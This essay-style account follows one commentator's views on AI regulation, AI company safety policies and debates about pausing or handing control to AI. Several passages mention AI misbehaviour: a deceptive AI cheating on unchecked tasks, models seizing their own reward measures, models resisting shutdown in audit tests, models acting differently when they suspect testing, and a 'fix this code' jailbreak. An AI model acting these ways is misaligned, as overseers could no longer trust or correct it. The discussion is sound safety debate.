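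Newsom had a point about thresholds, however, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A $100 million line would have missed increasingly capable models each year, which Mowshowitz had listed among the bill's weaknesses. The legislature had fixed the dollar amount because critics feared officials would lower it, so the bill couldn't adapt in the way Newsom said he wanted.

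### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal moratorium

Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require audits or impose a general duty to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz supported it as a useful transparency law that did less than SB 1047 would have. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's drafters for their restraint.

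Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million even if nobody has been hurt. The fine is small for such large companies, but in this respect SB 53 is stronger than the bill it replaced, SB 1047, which had lost its penalties for violations that hadn't yet caused harm in the amendments that worried Mowshowitz.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It resembled SB 1047 more closely, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Mowshowitz read it in full and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. She signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes also cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that.

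Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill. Mowshowitz had always said he would prefer a federal law, but the bill contained no federal safety law to replace the state ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In *AI #123*, Mowshowitz called the proposal "insane" and thought it had come dangerously close to passing. If he was right, the vote exaggerates the opposition, since many of the 99 would probably have accepted a moratorium a few days earlier.

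### Government control without rules

In June 2026 the federal government went much further than SB 1047 would have, without a new law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for general use. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to the company's statement, the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Willison (2026), a programmer who posted the statement on his blog, called the order "nuts". *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026), by the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, treated the order as a de facto ban.

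Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (2026) began, "No good policy gets announced shortly after 5pm eastern on a Friday." Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get security information out of Fable, and the White House treated this as a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards. In the third post of a follow-up series, *The Once and Future Fable 3: Fix This Code*, he reported that the method was to give the model faulty code and ask it to "fix this code". Katie Moussouris, the only outside expert known to have seen the report, found that Fable did nothing in it that older models wouldn't do.

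He proposed a test for anyone who still thought the danger was real. Some people would use Fable, with Amazon's method, to attack unpatched software that Mythos had found a way to break into and older models had not. Others would try with the older models. If Fable gave no advantage, the method had not enabled anything dangerous.

Yet he wants the government to be able to take a model offline if it has a good reason, with some deference in an emergency. In *The Once And Future Fable #2* he saw a possible benefit in the order, because it had shown that the government would act despite great economic cost, which people had often told safety advocates could never happen. He also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials first asked and argued afterwards, to set a precedent for less foolish requests. But officials who expect companies to obey first have less reason to explain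 themselves, a drawback he doesn't fully resolve.

The government let more than 100 American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. In return, Anthropic tightened its safeguards, which sent some ordinary programming requests to a weaker model. Mowshowitz called the outcome a big win in *Fable 6: The Return of the King*, but he still objected to the system behind it, because nobody knew which officials had to approve a model or what standard they applied. He suspected the officials didn't know either, and he called "fully winging it" the worst case. The problem also affected OpenAI, which the administration had asked to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

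### Where he and Ball still differ

Ball reached much the same diagnosis. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz summarized Ball as describing an improvised and involuntary approval process, run by people who didn't understand AI while the government's own testing centre was under a stop-work order. Ball proposed building on the state laws and the companies' safety frameworks, with private auditors checking compliance and the government supervising the auditors. These audits are quite close to the ones in SB 1047. Mowshowitz considered the proposal a reasonable start but "the least you can do".

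Ball thinks restricting access to the best models is incompatible with a democratic republic, while Mowshowitz thinks some restriction at the very frontier is necessary. Ball also wants the courts to recognize the making and use of frontier AI as protected expression. Mowshowitz doubts this would free anyone for long. If a court stopped the government from controlling how people use a dangerous model, he expects the government would stop companies from training it.

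Mowshowitz and Ball disagreed again when the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. Ball agreed with the ruling and saw private auditors as a way to keep technical questions out of politics. Mowshowitz thought the ruling would turn any AI regulator into a partisan weapon. He wrote that he used to favor exposing hypocrisy but now believes that officials who have to pretend to be neutral do less damage than those who don't.

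Ball and Mowshowitz also disagreed about who was to blame for the June order. Ball thought Anthropic was partly to blame, and that the White House had seen Fable's release as a move against it. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had told the government about the release beforehand and heard no objection, and that the official testing process wasn't due to start until the end of July. In early July Ball wrote that he didn't work at OpenAI "yet", so he had a stake in AI regulation when he later criticized it.

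Mowshowitz opposes selling advanced AI chips to China, and he liked SB 1047's customer checks partly because they would help enforce export controls. He considers open-weight models useful in many settings but impossible to make safe, and he would not allow the most capable ones. He also thinks an American ban would achieve little without China's cooperation.

### Advising donors

Mowshowitz also influences AI safety by advising on donations, mostly of other people's money. He has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes donations mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Recommenders read the applications and estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each charity, an amount that usually falls as the charity gets more money. A computer program then allocates each successive dollar to the charity where, by their estimates, it would do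 the most good.

In an invented example, a recommender has $160,000 to divide between two charities. The first dollar to charity A is worth 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $100,000. The first dollar to charity B is worth 6 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The first $40,000 goes to A, because each of those dollars is worth more there than the first dollar at B. After that, the program divides the money so that the next dollar is worth the same at both. A ends up with $60,000 and B with $100,000, and another dollar would be worth 4 points at either.

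The donors draw similar curves for the recommenders, to show how far they trust each one, and make the final decision. Each recommender controls only part of the money, so a charity can do well if one is very enthusiastic and the rest are indifferent. This helps unusual projects that a committee vote would reject. Recommenders also have a reason to hold back, because if two of them like the same charity, each would rather the other's share paid for it.

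When Mowshowitz first took part, in 2021, he struggled to find applications worth funding. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, their quality was higher, and he found far more good projects than the fund could pay for. That year he wrote "The Big Nonprofits Post" to share what he had learned with other donors, and he updated it in 2025. It drew heavily on the fund's applicants and added other organizations he knew. He included those he thought a donor could reasonably want to support, and gave his level of confidence and a rough idea of how much money each could use. He told readers to do their own research and not to treat an organization's absence as a bad sign. The post was a good starting point, but most of its judgments came from one person working quickly.

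Mowshowitz did not publish a 2026 edition of the list, explaining in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 1 December, that he hadn't had time to renew it. He gave some top choices and concentrated on Lightcone Commons, a fund for which he is a recommender. This suits donors who would rather delegate than work through a long list, but he is also asking them to give more money to a fund that his own judgment helps direct.

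The same post began with an appeal for his think tank, Balsa Research. Jennifer Chen, who runs it, asked for $650,000. Balsa usually raises about $100,000 a year, but in 2025 it raised $280,000 and was able to hire a maritime policy analyst in Washington. Raising $250,000 more would keep it going and pay for an editor, and the full $650,000 would also pay for specialists in national security, economics and drafting legislation.

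Chen argued that the timing was unusually good. The government had suspended the Jones Act for petroleum products in March 2026 because of the war with Iran. Balsa found that the ships the law protects stayed fully employed even as dozens of foreign tankers joined the trade. She quoted an estimate by Dylan Matthews of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving that a 1 percent chance of repealing the act ten years early would be worth $1.7 million in grants. By that measure, $650,000 would be well spent if it raised the chance by about 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so donors have to rely on their judgment of Balsa's work.

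Mowshowitz discloses these connections. He says that Balsa is his own organization. When he recommended Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, in 2024, he said that he had a conflict of interest. He disclosed that he sat on the board of Lightcone's former parent organization, that LessWrong carries his writing and that he had known the people involved for years.

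## Judging AI companies' safety plans, from 2023 to the 2026 dispute over stopping

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to solve superintelligence alignment within four years, using a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on a huge scale. Mowshowitz reviewed the plan in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023). He reacted to the plan itself with "Oh no," though he praised the resources and OpenAI's admission that existing methods would not work on a superintelligence.

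### An AI that does alignment research

Mowshowitz objects that alignment research needs so many general skills that an AI able to do it as well as a person could also do research on making AI more capable. OpenAI would therefore be building something close to AGI to learn how to align AGI, and it would have to align that first system without its help. The target was also narrow, because a helper well below human level would be of little use, while one well above it might be impossible to align, and the failure might go unnoticed.

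People would then have to judge the helper's work. Leike argued that checking is usually easier than doing, and gave games, consumer products and academic research as examples. Mowshowitz replied that judging a chess position takes nearly the same skill as choosing a move, and that building Twitter may be easier than working out what Twitter does to society. Leike had also cited 77 percent agreement on whether to accept a research paper, a rate Mowshowitz considered terrible. If two reviewers disagree about 23 percent of papers, one of them is wrong each time, so at least 11.5 percent of their verdicts are wrong. Mowshowitz estimated that at least one in eight were wrong, which is about right if reviewers err independently.

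A better average wouldn't have reassured him either. If people could easily check 99 tasks in every 100, a deceptive AI would cheat on the other one.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, described a related trade-off. If overseers approve only actions they understand, their AI will fall behind one that is judged by results. If they judge it by results, the AI may do best by seizing control of whatever measures them. Mowshowitz agreed, but noted that people accept the first drawback all the time when they manage talented employees, so they might accept it with AI too.

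Leike's best reply is that nobody has to check a superintelligence's work at the start. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he was aiming for a system roughly as smart as the best human alignment researchers. By January 2026 he was at Anthropic, and he developed the point in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). People can understand human-level alignment research because it is their own field. If humans could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an AI that matches them. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code, and the team could score progress in several areas of alignment.

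This is a better answer than the comparison with games and consumer products. But Leike admitted that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", where nobody has a reliable way to grade the answer. He counts automated alignment research among them. He hopes to get around this by automating the parts that people can score and leaving matters of taste to humans for now. A reader objected in the comments that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about safeguards that all fail together.

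### Reading the test results

Leike's main evidence came from automated auditing. In these tests, one model puts a second model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the second model could prevent by harming people, and a third model grades the response. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was better aligned than Sonnet 4.5 from September, which was much better aligned than the models from May. Leike called the method very imperfect but the best available.

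Companies publish results like these in their system cards, and Mowshowitz explained in his 2023 review why he wouldn't take them at face value. If a company trains away every fault its tests detect, only the faults its tests miss will remain. He expected AI auditors to become superhuman at finding problems that resemble old ones, but to remain worse than people at noticing that something is a bit off. He also warned that a model might detect that it was being tested and change its behavior.

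Leike has evidence on that last worry. His team found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. After they removed the data, the model was less suspicious and behaved better. If its good scores had come mainly from suspicion, removing the data should have lowered them. This is reassuring about one model, but it can't rule out faults that nobody thought to look for, which were Mowshowitz's main worry.

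### From trust to written rules

In 2023 Mowshowitz still gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt. Critics wanted the company to promise to stop building more capable models if it couldn't solve alignment in time. He would have welcomed such a promise, but thought OpenAI had already strongly implied one, since a company presumably wouldn't build something its own team hadn't managed to align.

That November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. In May 2024 Leike resigned, the superalignment team broke up, and Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. Both episodes made Mowshowitz less willing to rely on company promises. The board had the formal power to remove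 Altman but couldn't keep him out, and the people best placed to report a broken promise had a financial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic said in a statement in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, on LessWrong, that it too had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, though without threatening anyone's vested equity, and had been removing them since June.

Safety frameworks are meant to make such promises specific. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined one kind as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. Mowshowitz wanted to add the word "claims" to this definition, because the developer is judging itself. He also disliked the name because it assumes that a responsible way to scale exists, and suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments". METR expected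 voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

In his reviews, Mowshowitz repeatedly asks what triggers action, what the company must then do, who decides, and whether the company can rewrite the rule.

### Anthropic's policy in 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, similar to laboratory biosafety levels, and required stronger protections at each level. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities every time effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. One alarm would go off if a model passed half the tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries.

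Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, with a buffer of about six times the effective compute. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning would be tested again at four times the compute, before it reached the dangerous level at six times. This works only if abilities grow smoothly, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic relied far too much on that assumption.

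Mowshowitz was happier with what Anthropic had to do next. If it lacked the protections for the next level, it had to pause training. If a model had already passed that level, it had to lock down the model's weights and consider deleting them. Mowshowitz wanted deletion to be automatic at the higher levels, since by then the company's understanding of its models would have failed completely. He was harsher about the rule for models already on sale. If one turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop adding customers and assess the risk to existing ones. Mowshowitz wanted it to switch the model off before assessing the risk.

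*Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* praised Anthropic for making one person responsible for keeping the commitments and for promising to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Mowshowitz also valued the financial promise, and saw signs that Anthropic was acting on it. But the company would decide for itself whether an alarm was false, which he called a possible "takesies-backsies" clause. He acknowledged that if nobody could cancel an alarm, people would try to avoid setting it off.

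The answer to the fourth question was the weakest. Anthropic had not yet defined the protections for its fourth level and had only promised to define them by the time it reached the third. Mowshowitz called this promise an IOU.

### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund called it the most significant update so far. The old policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. The new one dropped several commitments, including the one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's reason was that it no longer thought holding back regardless of what its rivals did would make the world safer.

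Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the change inside the company, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Mowshowitz devoted the first part of his response to whether Anthropic had broken promises and whether it had benefited from people believing them. Karnofsky is right about the text, but the main reason to want such a promise is to counter competitive pressure, and a promise that lapses under that pressure does little to counter it.

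Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports that provide for outside review. Outsiders should learn more from these reports than from the 2023 policy, and outside review weakens the objection that Anthropic assesses itself. But the 2023 policy was clearer about what Anthropic would do if the results were bad. The version number also answers the fourth question, because Anthropic moved from 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months. SB 53 fines companies for breaking their published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

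### Anthropic and the welfare of its models

Mowshowitz is a customer of Anthropic as well as a critic. In late 2023 he considered it the only company with something approaching a responsible policy for releasing models, though not for training them. In November 2026 he called Claude Fable 5.2 "the new bazooka" for the hardest tasks, and in December he was still using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. But he thinks the company is helping to build something that might kill everyone, and that it could do more to bring about a pause.

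Mowshowitz cares about how companies treat their models, and has asked Anthropic to stop retiring old versions of Claude. In December 2026 he attacked a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The paper proposed "neutralization", which means engineering AIs so that nobody has grounds to claim they deserve rights. He called this a terrible approach even for people who have no moral objection to it, because it would damage both capability and alignment and make AIs and people adversaries. He suggested that anyone who doesn't want AIs that deserve rights should consider not building them, or look for a different design. This argument doesn't depend on whether today's models have experiences.

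### Should safety-minded companies stop first?

In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander published an essay against SURA, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By this he meant the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if others keep racing, that their safety-minded employees should quit whatever their role, and that a safety-minded country should restrict AI even if China doesn't.

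Alexander wants a global pause first, but he expects it to fail and thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives don't include one. In those futures, the companies that take alignment seriously need to be ahead so they can use their lead to work on safety before a more reckless rival catches up. If they stop or their best people leave, that chance mostly disappears. He also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

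Mowshowitz (2026) replied on 2 November in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He agreed that a global pause is best. He also agreed that humanity should prepare for not getting one, which he considered Alexander's strongest point, but he thought the world could do both without each person doing both. He expected reasonable forms of SURA to help even without a pause, though he wasn't sure, and he accepted that extreme forms could do harm. He also thought that resignations obviously work when people explain their alarm, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

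An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the odds of surviving a race. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening and would give humanity an 80 percent chance of survival, while a race led by safety-minded companies would give 40 percent. The overall chance of survival is 44 percent. If SURA raises the chance of a pause to 15 percent but cuts the odds of surviving a race by an eighth, to 35 percent, the overall chance falls to about 42 percent. Now suppose the odds of surviving a race start at only 10 percent. If SURA again raises the chance of a pause to 15 percent and cuts those odds by an eighth, the overall chance rises from 17 percent to about 19. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless during a race should therefore favor SURA even if Alexander is right about the harm it would do. Mowshowitz is unsure how hopeless it is, so he relies more on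 doubting that harm.

Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate between AIs as a safety method, thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, described a company that stops capability research on its own, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. This avoids most of the loss Alexander feared, because the company gives up only part of its lead. But the company has to say in advance how long it will wait, or rivals can just wait for the pause to end.

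Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued against the plan on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026). He wrote that Alexander had once taught him to prefer methods, such as honest debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing to build the most powerful AI because "we are the good guys" is not such a method, he said, since every side believes that about itself. Buterin thought the plan was in practice the same as openly nationalist calls for America to dominate AI, despite its gentler tone.

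Alexander answered that he fully supported bargaining. He wanted a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He objected to telling the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this answer and offers other comparisons. In one, a militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards.

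The comparisons to Ukraine and nuclear weapons differ from the AI race in whether the better side can win safely. A Ukrainian victory doesn't endanger Ukraine, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them. A company that wins the AI race has to build a dangerous AI and then make it safe in whatever time it has left. Alexander thinks a careful company with a lead has a decent chance of doing that, but his opponents doubt it. Everyone in the dispute would accept a mutual pause.

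### Working at an AI company

Mowshowitz's career advice has been less absolute than SURA, which by Alexander's definition has both alignment and capabilities workers quitting. In 2023 he was willing to believe that joining OpenAI's superalignment team could be right for someone who had asked hard questions and was prepared to quit, but he told such people to consider the British government's AI taskforce first. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2024, he again accepted alignment work at a company whose safety research was genuine, but told people not to take jobs advancing capabilities to gain experience or influence. He opens his 2026 essay by telling people helping to build something that might kill everyone that they should maybe stop. This is a stronger appeal than before, but it leaves room for the same distinction between alignment and capabilities work.

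He rejects political violence, and restated this in April 2026. The pressure he wants on companies comes from resignations, public argument and law.

### Pacing the frontier, and what comes after

By November 2026 the companies themselves were talking about slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano had warned that AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months and had called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for controlling the speed of progress in his "We Must Pace the Frontier" essays. The second essay listed five things that AI legislation should include and described steps that Anthropic had already taken alone. Mowshowitz also reported that OpenAI had published figures for its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, over time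 and had suggested that this could help people understand progress and pace the frontier.

Pacing gives people more time, but they still have to decide what a superintelligence would be for. On 4 December, Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Being Against Handoverism* that the companies have no plan for this, a position he calls "The Plan is No Plan". He opposes handing lasting power to AIs, but he thinks that once a superintelligence exists, every known alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, because there will be strong pressure to let the AIs decide. The only exception he knows of is not to build one.

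Some people openly favor a handover. An essay published by Forethought, a research organization, argues that AIs capable of moral reflection would be more likely than humans to get important moral questions right and avoid terrible mistakes. Others are resigned to it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quoted an employee of a leading AI company who didn't want a handover but couldn't see any other outcome once superintelligence arrived.

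The companies' leaders deny that they are planning a handover to AI. Leike rejected the idea, and OpenAI published an essay, which Mowshowitz called excellent, arguing that people must remain in control. When Axios reported that people inside Anthropic wanted humanity to surrender some decisions to AI, Amodei denied it. Mowshowitz thought the report was uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI agent lets it make some decisions, and he found that Amodei's denial matched his earlier public statements. The closest he could find to contrary evidence was a slide from 2023. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit.

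Boaz Barak of OpenAI gave the most concrete answer. He wants people to monitor AIs closely and to use aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world, which requires the aligned AIs to stay ahead. He accepts that this will fail at the current rate of progress. It would need a cap on that rate, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz praised Barak's post and counted it as support for his own view, since the plan amounts to improving current methods and hoping for a slower race. But Mowshowitz's alternative, not building superintelligence, has a similar gap. It also requires a limit that every leading company and country will respect, and nobody has yet got them to agree on one.
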